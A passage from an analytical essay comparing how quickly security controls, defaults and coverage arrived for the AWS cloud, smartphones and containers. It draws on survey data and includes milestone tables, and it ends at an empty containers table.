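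The new version arrived less than four months after Capital One's disclosure, but more than seven years after AWS began giving servers credentials this way. The lag was 13 years from the cloud's launch and about 4 from mainstream adoption. The delay was at least partly specific to Amazon. By 2024 Microsoft and Google were enforcing similar protections by default.

### Why half the servers took six years

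AWS left the old version running beside the new one so that existing programs would keep working. A server is protected only when its owner enforces IMDSv2, which means refusing requests in the old format. Datadog has tracked how many do:

| Year | Share of AWS servers that enforce IMDSv2 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | About 50% |
| 2026 | Not published |

The 2023 figure comes from Datadog (2023). The 2026 edition of the study has no figure for IMDSv2. Majority coverage therefore arrived in about 2025 or soon after, roughly six years after IMDSv2 was introduced.

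Datadog's data comes from its own customers. In 2022 it acknowledged this bias but argued that its customers were varied enough to represent AWS users. Companies that pay for monitoring are probably more careful than most, so true coverage may be lower than Datadog reports. The sample also grew from about 600 organisations in 2022 to thousands later, so some of the early rise could be due to the change in who was counted.

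In 2024 the average organisation enforced IMDSv2 on 47% of its servers, but only 32% of all servers had it enforced. The first figure weights every organisation equally, so the gap suggests that companies with many servers enforced it on a smaller share of them.

Datadog's 2024 data also show how systems already in use slow coverage. Of the servers launched in the previous two weeks, 42% enforced IMDSv2, compared with only 10% of those more than a year old. A server keeps its original setting until somebody changes the setting or replaces the server.

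But old servers weren't the main obstacle in 2024. Suppose every server less than a year old matched the newest ones, at 42%. To reach the overall figure of 32%, about 31% of all servers would have to be more than a year old:

0.69 × 42% + 0.31 × 10% ≈ 32%

Retiring all the old servers would then have raised coverage to 42%, while enforcing IMDSv2 on all the newer ones would have raised it to about 72%. If servers a few months old enforced IMDSv2 less often than the newest, the gap would be even wider. The lack of a secure default on new servers held coverage back more than the old servers did, though the old ones would still have kept it well short of 100%.

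AWS introduced IMDSv2 defaults in stages. In late 2022 it let the system images customers use to create servers require IMDSv2, and it did so in its own Amazon Linux 2023. In March 2024 it let customers require IMDSv2 by default for all new servers in an account, one region at a time (AWS, 2024). AWS's *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2* describes the move to a general default as still under way and advises customers to check servers created before mid-2024. In 2025 Tafani-Dereeper wrote that new servers still often accepted both versions.

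Many owners could have enforced the new version sooner without disrupting anything. In 2024, 70% of servers had used only the new version in the previous two weeks, but just 32% enforced it. So at least 38% of all servers, more than half of those without enforcement, probably didn't need the old version.

It is hard to know which servers those are. Datadog Security Labs' *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) describes the work involved, in which a mistake can break an important service. A company first has to find the programs that still use the old version, which is hard when one server runs many containers. It then has to work out which team owns each program, get that team to update it, and only then refuse the old requests.

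### Access keys are getting older

An access key is a password that lets a program use an AWS account, and it works until somebody disables it. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) shows that the share of AWS users with keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. On Google's cloud, the share of comparable accounts with keys that old rose from about 17% to 29%, while on Microsoft's it fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to 13%.

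AWS customers have been able to use expiring credentials instead of long-lived keys since 2011. The CIS checklist of 2016 called for replacing keys every 90 days, but in 2022 about three quarters of AWS users with an active key had one older than that. Roughly a tenth of organisations had a working key for the root user, which has unlimited power over an account. Some of these keys were 13 years old and predated IAM, AWS's system for managing users and permissions.

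Datadog counts only users who still have an active key, which may account for some of the recent rise. When careful companies delete their keys, forgotten keys elsewhere make up more of the remainder. Companies have been moving away from one kind of long-lived credential. The share whose staff sign in to AWS only through a central company login rose from 55% in 2024 to 63% in 2026. But 43% of AWS users had an active key created in the past year, so customers are still making new ones.

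Truffle Security found more than 9,000 AWS key pairs that were public and still active (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*). A data perimeter can limit the damage from leaked keys by rejecting valid credentials unless the request comes from a trusted account or network. In 2026, 55% of organisations in Datadog's study used one in some form, up from 40% a year earlier. Most protected individual resources, and only 2.3% used the main type of policy that can cover many accounts.

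Keys have no equivalent of the bucket default, because cancelling old keys would stop any programs that still depend on them, whereas AWS can close new buckets without disturbing old ones. Some services also create new long-lived keys automatically. Microsoft's cloud does this for its AI services, and 97% of the organisations using those services leave this unchanged.

### From Dome9 to Wiz

A market for cloud security tools existed well before Wiz started in 2020. Dome9, Evident.io and RedLock all date from the first half of the 2010s. Their products came to include scanners that checked a customer's cloud settings against a set of rules and reported problems such as publicly accessible storage buckets. The industry later named this cloud security posture management.

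Larger security companies bought all three in 2018. Palo Alto Networks paid $300 million for Evident.io and $173 million for RedLock, and Check Point bought Dome9 for about $175 million. Wiz then offered a product that could examine a whole cloud without installing software on each server, and show how an attacker could combine several minor flaws to reach valuable data. In March 2025 Google agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion, about 49 times the combined price of the other three.

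Rebholz and Drata both treat Wiz's founding as the end of the cloud's delay. But customers could buy a tool to find open storage buckets years before that, and blocking public access became the default for new buckets three years after Wiz was founded.

Spending hasn't produced much confidence so far. *Cloud Security Maturity Lags Despite Widespread Adoption, SANS Warns* (Maundrill, 2026) reports on a survey of 400 IT and security professionals by SANS, a security training organisation. Their organisations had largely moved to the cloud, with 93% running live business systems there and 73% having a dedicated cloud security team or role, but only 40% of respondents called their cloud security strategy advanced or optimised. These ratings are self-assessments, and standards may rise as teams learn more. Still, misconfiguration caused 45% of critical incidents, about twice the share caused by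 stolen credentials, and 49% of organisations needed more than a day to close a known critical gap.

### The cloud's milestones

The table uses Amazon's launch date and the estimated date of 2015 for mainstream adoption. The lags in brackets are again measured from mainstream adoption, so moving that date by two years would change each lag by two years. The baseline is the CIS checklist for the whole platform. It predates IMDSv2, which a later edition requires, as Tenable's *5.7 Ensure that the EC2 Metadata Service only allows IMDSv2* shows.

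The date of the first harm from open buckets is uncertain because exposure often leaves no sign of who read the files. Tafani-Dereeper dates the earliest breaches through public cloud storage to 2010 or earlier, but the Dow Jones case gives a firmer date of 2017. For stolen account credentials, the table uses 2014, when an intruder deleted most of the data of the hosting company Code Spaces.

| Problem | Launch | Mainstream adoption | First serious harm | First dedicated control | Published baseline | Secure default | Majority coverage |
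|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open storage buckets | 2006 | About 2015 | 2010–2017 | 2018 (3) | 2016 (1) | 2023 (8) | By 2023 (8 or less) |
| Credentials stolen through the metadata service | 2006 | About 2015 | By 2019 | 2019 (4) | 2016 (1) | Partial from 2022 (7) | About 2025 (10) |
| Stolen account credentials | 2006 | About 2015 | By 2014 | 2011 (−4) | 2016 (1) | None for access keys by 2026 (over 11) | By 2024 for staff logins (9 or less); unknown for programs |

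## How long did smartphones take?

Phone owners had to configure far less of their own security than cloud customers did, because Apple and Google built several important controls into their systems before most people owned a smartphone. Repairs were slower. A fix for a flaw in Android had to pass through several companies before it reached a phone, and many phones never received it.

Apple released the first iPhone in June 2007 and opened the App Store in July 2008. The first Android phone went on sale that October. In 2013 Pew Research Center found for the first time that a majority of US adults (56%) owned a smartphone, so mainstream adoption dates from that year.

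### Controls that came with the app stores

Programs on the first iPhone ran with full control of the phone, and within weeks of its launch researchers showed that a malicious web page could take it over. Apple didn't let other companies write apps for the iPhone until July 2008, when it introduced sandboxing, code signing and store review at the same time.

On a phone, a sandbox confines each app to its own files, and the app must request anything else, such as the user's location, from the system. A program on a desktop computer of the time could usually read everything its user could, so a malicious game could copy the user's tax return. Android sandboxes each app by giving it a separate user account, which reuses the barriers that had long separated people on a shared computer.

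Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to an app, and the signature stops matching if anyone changes the code. The iPhone runs only apps whose signature traces back to Apple. Android developers sign their own apps, so the signature proves only that an update comes from whoever wrote the original.

Apple also reviewed every app before listing it, and iPhone owners had no approved way to install apps from elsewhere. Google's store published apps without checking them first, and Android users could install apps from other sources.

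*Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) describes the sandbox as the best place to stop an attack. An app can behave well during review and download malicious code later, or an attacker on the network can insert code into a legitimate app. A store can't reliably catch either attack, but a working sandbox limits the damage from both.

However, the sandbox is itself software with flaws. In March 2011 Google removed more than 50 apps from its store after outsiders found malware called DroidDream in them. The malware broke out of the sandbox through flaws that Google had already fixed in newer versions of Android, so it worked only on phones that hadn't received the fix. Apple's review failed in 2015, when it missed malware in apps that Chinese developers had unknowingly built with a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools.

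### Screening, permissions and encryption

In February 2012 Google announced that it was automatically scanning its app store for malware. That November it released Verify Apps, which checks apps from any source during installation. At first the feature needed the newest version of Android, but in 2013 Google extended it to most older phones through its own background services, without waiting for phone makers to release updates.

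By the last quarter of 2016, fewer than 0.71% of devices had a harmful app installed, according to Google's *Android Security 2016 Year in Review*. That is still up to about seven million devices per billion, and the figure covers only apps that Google had recognised as harmful.

The newest figures are for 2025, when Google kept 1.75 million apps that broke its rules off its store and found more than 27 million new malicious apps outside it. Its fraud protection, which covers 2.8 billion devices, also blocked 266 million risky installations, or roughly one installation for every ten devices. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* puts the number of apps kept off the store in 2024 at 2.36 million. The fall may mean that fewer criminals are trying, as Google suggests, but the number would also fall if more bad apps were getting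 through.

Android was also slow to give users control over what apps could do. Until 2015, it listed the permissions an app requested at installation, and users had to accept them all or not install the app. Android 6.0 began asking for permission when an app first tried to use, say, the microphone, and users could withdraw permission later. Developers could avoid this by continuing to build for an older version of Android. Google stopped this for app updates in November 2018 by requiring them to target a much newer version, a rule that Carter, Thomas and Beresford describe in *The lifetime of an Android API vulnerability*.

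Encryption protects the data on a lost phone. iPhones had the hardware for it from 2009, but the owner's passcode didn't protect most of the data by default until 2014. Google planned to require encryption by default on new Android phones that year, then relaxed the requirement because encryption slowed some models down.

| Control | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 2008 | 2008 |
| Code signing | 2008, by Apple | 2008, by the developer |
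| Store screening | 2008 | 2012 |
| Permission requests during use | 2008 for location, 2012 for contacts and photos | 2015 |
| Encryption by default | 2014 | 2015 on fast new phones, 2019 on all new phones |

### Stagefright and the monthly updates

In July 2015 Joshua Drake, of the security company Zimperium, disclosed a set of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that processes video. On many phones, an attacker who knew the victim's number could send a video message that ran malicious code before the victim opened it. Zimperium estimated that 950 million phones were vulnerable. No mass attack is known to have followed, but the disclosure showed that Google had no quick way to fix most Android phones.

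Google started monthly security updates that August. Its Android team later said Stagefright was the reason, in a post quoted by Pindrop, a voice security company. Each month Google publishes a bulletin of flaws and fixes, and every phone displays a "patch level", a date that shows which bulletins its software covers.

Fixes were published every month, but many phones didn't receive them that often. Samsung had promised fast updates in 2015, but by early 2017 it was sending them to many phones only once a quarter, according to Neowin's *Google admits half of Android devices in use had not received a security update in 2016*. Google (2017) acknowledged that about half of the devices in use at the end of 2016 had gone a year without a security update. ITPro's *Half of Android devices failed to get security updates last year* reports that more than 735 million devices did get one that year.

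### How many phones were exposed, and for how long?

Two University of Cambridge studies from 2015 measured the problem. In the first, Thomas and colleagues used data from 20,400 Android phones whose owners had installed a research app that recorded the phone's software version each day. They compared those versions with a list of 11 critical flaws that affected Android phones of every make. They classed a phone as insecure if it ran a vulnerable version and hadn't received any update that might have contained the fix.

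Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7% of phones were insecure. This average excludes phones that had received an update of unknown content, so the proven share of all phones was lower. But the list of flaws was short and the sample contained more new software than Google's own figures did, both of which would make exposure look smaller than it was. Phones received an average of 1.26 updates a year.

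The study also scored each phone maker out of 10:

score = 4f + 3u + 6 / (1 + eᵐ)

Here *f* is the share of a maker's phones free of known critical flaws, *u* is the share running the newest version the maker had shipped, and *m* is the average number of known flaws the maker hadn't fixed on any phone. Google's Nexus phones scored 5.17, LG 3.97 and Samsung 2.75. Walton, a Bangladeshi brand, scored 0.27. Google partly funded the research, according to Android Authority (2015), but its top score isn't surprising, because Nexus phones got their updates straight from Google.

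Many more phones are vulnerable than infected. The 0.71% figure for harmful apps comes from the year after the study ended, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the vulnerable phones never had an app that exploited them.

The second study asked how long a flaw survives after Google fixes it in a new version of Android. Thomas, Beresford and colleagues (2015), in *The Lifetime of Android API vulnerabilities*, used Google's monthly counts of the versions in use. They found that the share of phones without a given version stayed near 100% for a while and then shrank by a roughly constant percentage each day:

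share not updated = e^(−0.0026 × (t − 80.7))

Here *t* is the number of days since release, and the formula applies after day 80.7. On this curve, a new version reaches half of all phones after 347 days and 95% after 1,230 days, or 3.4 years.

The researchers applied the model to a flaw in how apps display web content. Many apps show advertisements as small web pages and let those pages call some of the app's functions. The flaw let a malicious advertisement call far more than the developer intended, and so run any code inside the app. Google released a fix with Android 4.2 in October 2012. The study predicted that 95% of phones would have that version or a newer one by December 2017, 5.17 years after its release. This is longer than the average curve implies, probably because recent versions had been spreading more slowly than early ones.

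The forecast was slightly pessimistic. Carter and colleagues found that phones reached the 95% mark in May 2017, after about four years and seven months, and 98.2% two years later. Even then, a phone was fully safe only if its apps had also changed. In 2014, 21.8% of the 102,174 apps that Thomas and colleagues scanned were still built in a way that exposed them to the flaw on phones with Android 4.2.

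### Who held up the fixes

Android contains software from many suppliers, including the Linux kernel and drivers from chip makers such as Qualcomm, so some fixes start outside Google. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) found that Android's patches came an average of 308 days after Qualcomm's and 325 days after Linux's. The phone maker then adapts the update to each model and tests it. Mobile carriers often test it again before letting it reach phones on their networks.

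Updates are expensive to prepare because there are so many combinations of model, country and carrier. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) reports that Samsung would have to prepare about 20,000 variations of each update to cover them all. Makers also had little financial incentive to do this work, since they had already been paid for the phone and buyers couldn't easily tell which brands would keep their phones safe.

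The exposure study offers good evidence that phone makers were the main obstacle. Once an update was available for a given model, half of those phones had it within 30 days, but a new Android version took about 350 days to reach half of all phones. Thomas and colleagues concluded that users weren't the bottleneck, since they installed updates fairly quickly when they could.

### How Google got round the phone makers

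Google had bypassed phone makers with Verify Apps in 2013, and it gradually did the same with parts of Android itself. Project Treble, announced in 2017, separated the core of Android from the chip maker's code so that a phone maker could update one without reworking the other. The average wait for a new Android version fell from 192 days for the 2016 release to 118 days for the 2018 release, according to Slashdot's *A look at the amount of time smartphone vendors have taken*. Two slow makers hadn't yet delivered the 2018 version, so the final average was probably higher.

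Treble did less to speed up monthly security fixes. In *Deploying Android Security Updates*, Jones, Yen and colleagues compared Google's bulletins with 1,953 update announcements from the four largest US carriers between 2015 and 2019. Phone makers and carriers added a median of 24 days, and users took another 11 to install the update. Updates reached phones with Treble 7 days sooner on average, but still took 19 days.

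Project Mainline, which arrived with Android 10 in 2019, goes further by splitting some system components into modules that Google can update directly, without the phone maker or carrier. The October 2026 version figures in *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (Sharma, 2026) add up to 88.3% of active devices on Android 11 or newer, and those devices should be able to receive at least some fixes this way. Updates to the Linux kernel and the chip maker's drivers still have to go through the phone maker and carrier.

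### How long updates take now

Acar and colleagues collected 367,000 update records for 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. They found that the 24-day delay holds only for phones on a monthly schedule. The delay was 41 days for phones that makers had moved to quarterly updates and 63 days for those moved to twice-yearly updates. Xiaomi cut its average from 163 days for the December 2018 patch level to 25 days in 2023. Samsung's average of 140 days is inflated because the company gave phones some old patch levels years late. Patch levels since mid-2018 reached most of its devices in about 70 days.

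Google's Pixel phones, the successors to Nexus, got every monthly update without delay in the same study. But in *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) found that fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones. The results differ because Acar and colleagues measured the delay from when Google published its bulletin, while Shehada and Qian measured it from when Linux developers published the fix. Only 3 of the 17 flaws in *Aftershock* had appeared in Google's bulletins, so a phone with the latest patch level could still lack a fix that anybody could read online.

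The 181-day figure comes from only eight cases, each a single flaw on a single Pixel model. Nine other cases still had no fix when the study ended, after a median wait of at least 154 days. Most of the delay came late in the chain. In a larger set of 201 cases, fixes reached Google's own monthly kernel releases in a median of 21.5 days.

Chip makers add their own delays before phone makers can get a fix. Security researchers usually give a company 90 days before they publish a flaw. Samsung's chip business met that deadline for 46.9% of the flaws outsiders reported, and Qualcomm for 19.9%, according to *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024).

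New Android versions also seem to spread more slowly than they did in 2015. In October 2026, three years after Android 14's release, 56.4% of active devices had that version or newer. Only 41.1% had Android 15 or newer, two years after its release. A version now takes between two and three years to reach half of all devices, compared with 347 days on the Cambridge curve. This is partly because people keep phones longer and fewer are buying their first, so new phones make up a smaller share of those in use. The version number matters less than it used to, because a phone can receive monthly fixes without changing version.

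Phones become much riskier when updates stop. Acar and colleagues estimate that a phone accumulates 382 known flaws in the two years after its last update, about 50 of them critical. In 2023 Google extended security support for Pixel phones from five years to seven, according to *Predicting Likely-Vulnerable Code Changes* (2024). Longer support helps only people who buy a phone that comes with it.

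### Managing company phones

Companies whose staff read email on their phones want some control over how those phones are set up. BlackBerry, which dominated business phones before the iPhone, let administrators set password rules and erase a lost phone remotely. Administrators could do both on the iPhone from July 2008, through Microsoft's email server. In 2010 Apple and Google opened their systems to mobile device management, in which a phone enrols with a company server that can enforce settings on it.

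Companies can also use these tools to put pressure on slow updaters. Microsoft's management service, Intune, lets a company set a minimum patch level and deny email to phones below it. Among the 100 phone models most often enrolled in Intune, most had an update available in the month of Google's bulletin or the month after.

Large software companies bought their way into this market within about three years:

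| Date | Deal |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | Citrix agrees to buy Zenprise |
| November 2013 | IBM agrees to buy Fiberlink |
| January 2014 | VMware agrees to buy AirWatch for about $1.5 billion |
| June 2014 | MobileIron lists on the stock market and raises $100 million |
| September 2015 | BlackBerry agrees to buy Good Technology for $425 million |

The market therefore matured between five and eight years after the iPhone's launch, around the time smartphones became mainstream. The 14- and 20-year estimates for the cloud count up to the founding of a leading company. By that measure, the delay for smartphones would be zero or negative, because MobileIron started in 2007, the same year as the iPhone, and AirWatch in 2003.

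### The smartphone's milestones

The table covers both iPhones and Android phones for built-in controls and company management. It covers only Android for updates, because Apple could always send fixes to iPhones without going through other phone makers. The built-in controls are the sandbox, code signing and Apple's store review. DroidDream marks the first serious harm for both built-in controls and updates because it exploited a weakness in each. The baseline is the June 2013 guide to managing mobile devices from NIST, the US standards agency, which had issued more general advice on phones in 2008.

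The year when most devices were covered is hardest to pin down for security updates. About half of Android devices received one in 2016. Jones and colleagues cite a Google report that 84% more devices received a security update in the last quarter of 2018 than a year earlier, so most were probably getting at least one a year by then. Numbers in brackets are again years from mainstream adoption.

| Problem | Launch | Mainstream adoption | First serious harm | First dedicated control | Published baseline | Secure default | Majority coverage |
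|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps (built-in controls) | 2007 | 2013 | 2011 | 2008 (−5) | 2013 (0) | 2008 (−5) | By 2009 (−4) |
| Unfixed flaws (Android updates) | 2008 | 2013 | 2011 | 2015 (2) | 2013 (0) | Partial from 2019 (6) | About 2018 for one update a year (5); unknown for prompt updates |
| Unmanaged company phones | 2007 | 2013 | Unclear | 2008 (−5) | 2013 (0) | None, since each company has to enrol its phones | Unknown |

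## How long did containers take?

Containers spread after the cloud did, and many of the companies that adopted them already had cloud security staff. If experience with one platform shortens the delay on the next, security tooling should have caught up with containers faster than it did with the cloud.

A container is a running copy of an image, the package that holds the program and the files it needs. Developers keep images in online collections called registries. Docker Hub, the best known, lets anyone download its public images.

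A virtual machine also packages a program, but it includes a whole operating system with its own kernel, the core that controls memory, files and hardware. *Managing Security Issues in Software Containers* (Sroor, Mohanani and colleagues, 2025) explains that containers are lighter because they share the kernel of the machine they run on. The kernel keeps them apart by giving each a restricted view of the machine. A flaw in the kernel, or in the software that starts containers, can therefore let an attacker escape one container and reach all the others on that machine. Virtual machines don't provide perfect isolation either. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of both technologies, describes the two as exposing different parts of the host to attack.

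A large application may need hundreds of containers on dozens of machines. Kubernetes, which began at Google, chooses a machine for each container and restarts containers that fail. It handles containers in pods, which are groups of one or more that run together. The machines it manages form a cluster, and anyone with full control of Kubernetes controls everything in that cluster.

### When did containers become mainstream?

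Docker first demonstrated its software publicly on 15 March 2013 (Docker, 2022), and Kubernetes 1.0 followed in July 2015. The idea was older. LWN, a Linux news site, traces it to the "jails" of the FreeBSD operating system, followed by Linux implementations from 2005 and 2006. But Docker made containers easy to build and share, so 2013 is the more useful launch date.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees Kubernetes, has run surveys since 2016. The table combines results from CNCF (2018), CNCF (2020) and Container Journal's *CNCF survey finds increased dependency on containers, Kubernetes* (2020).

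| Year | Containers in production | Kubernetes in production |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 23% | Not given |
| 2018 | 73% | 58% |
| 2019 | 84% | 78% |
| 2020 | 92% | 83% |

These figures are almost certainly too high for companies in general. The first survey had 99 respondents. CNCF's *Container management trends* (2017) reports that 73% of respondents in November 2016 worked for technology companies, including some that sold cloud management tools. Respondents in the next round, reported in CNCF's *Survey shows Kubernetes leading orchestration platform* (2017), were again people attending a Kubernetes conference.

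Later surveys reached more people but also have problems. CNCF's *Annual Survey 2021* (2022) reports that 96% of organisations were using or evaluating Kubernetes, and cites a separate study in which 31% of backend developers used it. In the 2022 survey, CNCF found 44% using containers for nearly all applications and 35% for at least a few in production. The total of 79% is well below the 92% of two years earlier. A change in who answered seems a more likely cause than companies giving up containers. In 2023 CNCF stopped asking the adoption questions of people whose employers mainly sold such products.

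The cloud management company RightScale (2018) surveyed a broader group of cloud users. Docker adoption rose from 35% in 2017 to 49% in January 2018, when Kubernetes adoption was 27%. A year later, Kubernetes had reached 48%. Mainstream adoption therefore dates from about 2018 for containers and 2019 for Kubernetes. RightScale's respondents probably used the cloud more than most companies, so both dates could be too early.

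### Scanners, roles and checklists

An image doesn't change once built, so if a library in it turns out to have a flaw, every container started from that image has the flaw until a developer builds a new version. Image scanners list the software in an image and check it against databases of known flaws. CoreOS, a Linux company, released a free scanner called Clair in November 2015, and Docker announced its own the same month.

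Kubernetes tested role-based access control, which lets an administrator give each person or program only the permissions their role requires, in 2016. The project's standard installer turned the feature on by default in March 2017, and it became stable that September.

Guidance also came early. The Center for Internet Security published a checklist for Docker in April 2015 and one for Kubernetes in 2017. NIST (2017) released SP 800-190, its guide to container security, in September 2017, less than six months after the first draft. Containers were then "slowly finding adoption in production", according to NIST's *Security Assurance for Linux Containers*, so the guide was ready before most companies needed it. The US National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, published a Kubernetes hardening guide only in August 2021. The March 2022 update, which NSA (2022) summarises,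 recommends scanning containers, running them with as few privileges as possible and separating their networks.

### Tesla and runC

In February 2018 the cloud security company RedLock reported that intruders had entered one of Tesla's Kubernetes clusters through an administrative console with no password and used it to mine cryptocurrency. One pod also contained keys to Tesla's Amazon account. A password on the console would have kept the intruders out without any better tooling.

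Attackers had already used Docker Hub to spread cryptocurrency mining programs. Starting in 2017, one account uploaded 17 malicious images, which users downloaded more than five million times before Docker removed them in May 2018. A scanner that looks for known flaws in libraries can miss a mining program that someone added on purpose.

This kind of theft is still common. In Red Hat's *The state of cloud-native security* (2026), a survey of 600 IT professionals in 2025, about 40% reported at least one case of hijacked computing power in the past year. Red Hat sells container security. Its headline figure of 97% with at least one incident is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts finding a known flaw in running software, which can mean that a scanner worked as intended.

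A more fundamental flaw was disclosed in February 2019 in runC, which Docker and Kubernetes both relied on to start containers. A malicious container could overwrite the host's copy of runC, and the next time the host used it, the attacker's code ran with full control of the machine. The attack worked only if the container ran as root, the Linux user allowed to do almost anything, and the host treated that user as its own root. Developers released fixes with the disclosure.

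### Why Kubernetes withdrew its first pod policy

Role-based access control decides whether someone may create a pod but doesn't check the pod's settings. With that control alone, anyone allowed to create a pod for a simple web server could also create one that gave them a command prompt with full access to the host. Kubernetes had included PodSecurityPolicy since version 1.3, released in 2016, to fill this gap. Administrators wrote policies listing the permitted settings, and Kubernetes rejected pods that broke them.

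Sable (2021) explains in *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation* why Kubernetes gave up on the feature. Access rules determined which policy applied to which pod, which confused nearly everyone who tried it. Administrators could easily grant more access than they intended and had trouble finding out which policy was in force. A policy could also change certain pod settings instead of rejecting the pod.

The worst fault was probably the lack of a trial mode, which Content Security Policy had on the web. An administrator with a thousand running pods had to enforce a policy to find out which ones it would break. For the same reason, Kubernetes could never turn the feature on by default.

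The policy never reached stable status, according to Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy* (2022), and Kubernetes removed it in version 1.25, in August 2022. Its replacement, Pod Security admission, became stable in the same version, six years after the first policy. It offers three ready-made levels, called privileged, baseline and restricted. Administrators could introduce it safely because it can warn about violations or log them without blocking anything. But the default level is privileged, which permits everything, so administrators still had to select a stricter one.

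### Why user namespaces took ten years

The pod policies restrict what a container may request. User namespaces instead make root inside the container harmless outside it. Linux identifies users by number, and root is user 0. Without a user namespace, user 0 in the container is also user 0 on the host, so an attacker who escapes the container controls the machine. With one, the kernel maps the container's user 0 to an ordinary user on the host, such as user 100,000. Used properly, user namespaces would have stopped the runC attack of 2019. Kubernetes (2025) demonstrates that they also limit a runC flaw from 2024.

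Docker offered user namespaces as an option in February 2016. According to Kubernetes (2026), they were proposed for Kubernetes at about the same time but became stable only in April 2026.

Much of the delay came from file ownership. If the container's user 0 is really user 100,000, it can't open files that belong to the host's user 0. Kubernetes first had to change the owner of every file in the storage attached to a pod, which made large pods very slow to start. Linux 5.12, released in 2021, solved this by translating the user numbers when it attaches the storage, without changing the files. Each type of file system then had to add support for this separately. The temporary file system through which pods normally receive their access token gained support only in Linux 6.3, in 2023.

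Kubernetes made user namespaces available without special configuration in April 2025, but users must still enable them for each pod by setting `hostUsers: false`. Most applications need no other change, though programs that load code into the host's kernel can't use the feature. A related feature, which lets Kubernetes' own software run on each machine without root, moved into beta in September 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026).

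One default even became less secure. In February 2016 Docker began filtering the requests that containers make to the kernel, which blocks some escape routes. Kubernetes turned that filter off for the containers it ran. A setting to restore it across a whole machine became stable in 2023, but administrators have to turn it on.

In its 2021 report, the security company Sysdig found that 58% of its customers' containers ran as root. In its 2022 report, the figure was 76%. The share with full privileges must be lower, because "privileged" is a separate setting that gives a container nearly all the host's powers. Some networking and monitoring tools need that setting.

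### What do public images contain?

Researchers have been scanning Docker Hub for over a decade and have kept finding images with known flaws. In 2015 the start-up BanyanOps found high-priority flaws in more than 30% of the official images, which Docker helps to curate. Two years later a team at North Carolina State University scanned 356,218 images and found an average of more than 180 known flaws per image. In 2020 Norwegian researchers examined 2,500 images and found that 17.8% had no known flaws. In late 2024 the security company NetRise reported an average of 604 flaws per image across 70 popular images.

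These numbers can't be read as a trend because the studies chose images differently and used different scanners. The number of flaws that researchers catalogue each year also rose roughly sixfold between 2015 and 2024, so a scan of an unchanged image can find more flaws every year. Many flaws are also in software that the container never uses. Sysdig reported in 2023 that only 15% of the serious flaws with an available fix were in packages its customers' containers loaded.

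Public images remained full of detectable flaws even though scanners were available throughout this period. A scanner can find a flaw, but someone still has to rebuild the image to fix it. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) points out that containers make developers largely responsible for fixes that an operations team used to install. In December 2025 Docker began giving away more than 1,000 stripped-down images with very few known flaws, which removes some of that work for developers who choose them.

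To guard against tampering, a developer signs an image, and the cluster refuses any image whose signature doesn't match. In Red Hat's survey, 49% of organisations used signing and verification, though not necessarily for every image.

### Twistlock, Aqua and StackRox

The container security companies StackRox, founded in 2014, and Twistlock and Aqua, founded in 2015, all started within about two years of Docker's debut. Palo Alto Networks, which had bought Evident.io and RedLock in 2018, agreed to buy Twistlock for about $410 million in May 2019. Red Hat announced its purchase of StackRox in January 2021. Aqua was still independent in March 2021, when investors valued it at more than $1 billion.

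These companies also helped shape the guidance. John Morello, who co-wrote the *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190; Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017), worked at Twistlock, according to the guide's title page. The guide recommends scanners made specifically for containers. The advice was sound, since older scanners often couldn't see inside images, but Twistlock sold container scanners and stood to benefit from it.

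### Was this the shortest lag?

The answer depends on the starting point. The ranges below cover the different problems on each platform, in years.

| Platform | Launch to first dedicated control | Launch to published baseline | Mainstream adoption to first dedicated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 to 8 | 9 to 12 | −5 to −1 |
| Cloud | 5 to 13 | 10 | −4 to 4 |
| Smartphones | 1 to 7 | 5 to 6 | −5 to 2 |
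| Containers | 2 to 3 | 2 | −3 to −2 |

Containers clearly reached a security baseline fastest. Smartphones got their first controls sooner than containers for malicious apps, but later for updates. Containers' lead is smaller when measured from mainstream adoption, because companies adopted them so quickly. The first image scanner came two years after containers launched and three years before they became mainstream, whereas web encryption came four years after the web launched but five years before it became mainstream.

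Container security tools caught up quickly partly because they built on earlier work, only some of which came from the cloud. Clair could work immediately because Linux distributors already published lists of flaws in their packages. The 2015 Docker checklist came out ten months before the one for Amazon's cloud, so it can't have been copied from it. It drew on long practice in securing Linux servers. The cloud's contribution is easier to see in operations. According to Datadog data in CNCF's 2021 survey, nearly 90% of Kubernetes users relied on a cloud provider's managed service, up from nearly 70% a year earlier. The provider can update much of such a cluster itself.

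There is less evidence on staff. The 15 practitioners in the first round of interviews by Sroor and colleagues had worked in IT for an average of 11 years, but none had more than eight years with containers, so at least some brought older experience. That experience didn't help where the job had moved to developers, and it couldn't speed up user namespaces, which had to wait for changes to the Linux kernel. Containers got scanners and checklists quickly because of what they inherited from older platforms, but safe defaults inside Kubernetes took as long as they had on those platforms or still haven't arrived.

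### The milestones for containers

In the table, the first dedicated control against escapes is Docker's optional user namespaces. Counting the container's built-in isolation instead would make the lag from launch zero. The baselines are the Center for Internet Security's checklists, as for the cloud. Using SP 800-190 for Docker would move its baseline date from 2015 to 2017. Numbers in brackets are years from mainstream adoption.

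| Problem | Launch | Mainstream adoption | First serious harm | First dedicated control | Published baseline | Secure default | Majority coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
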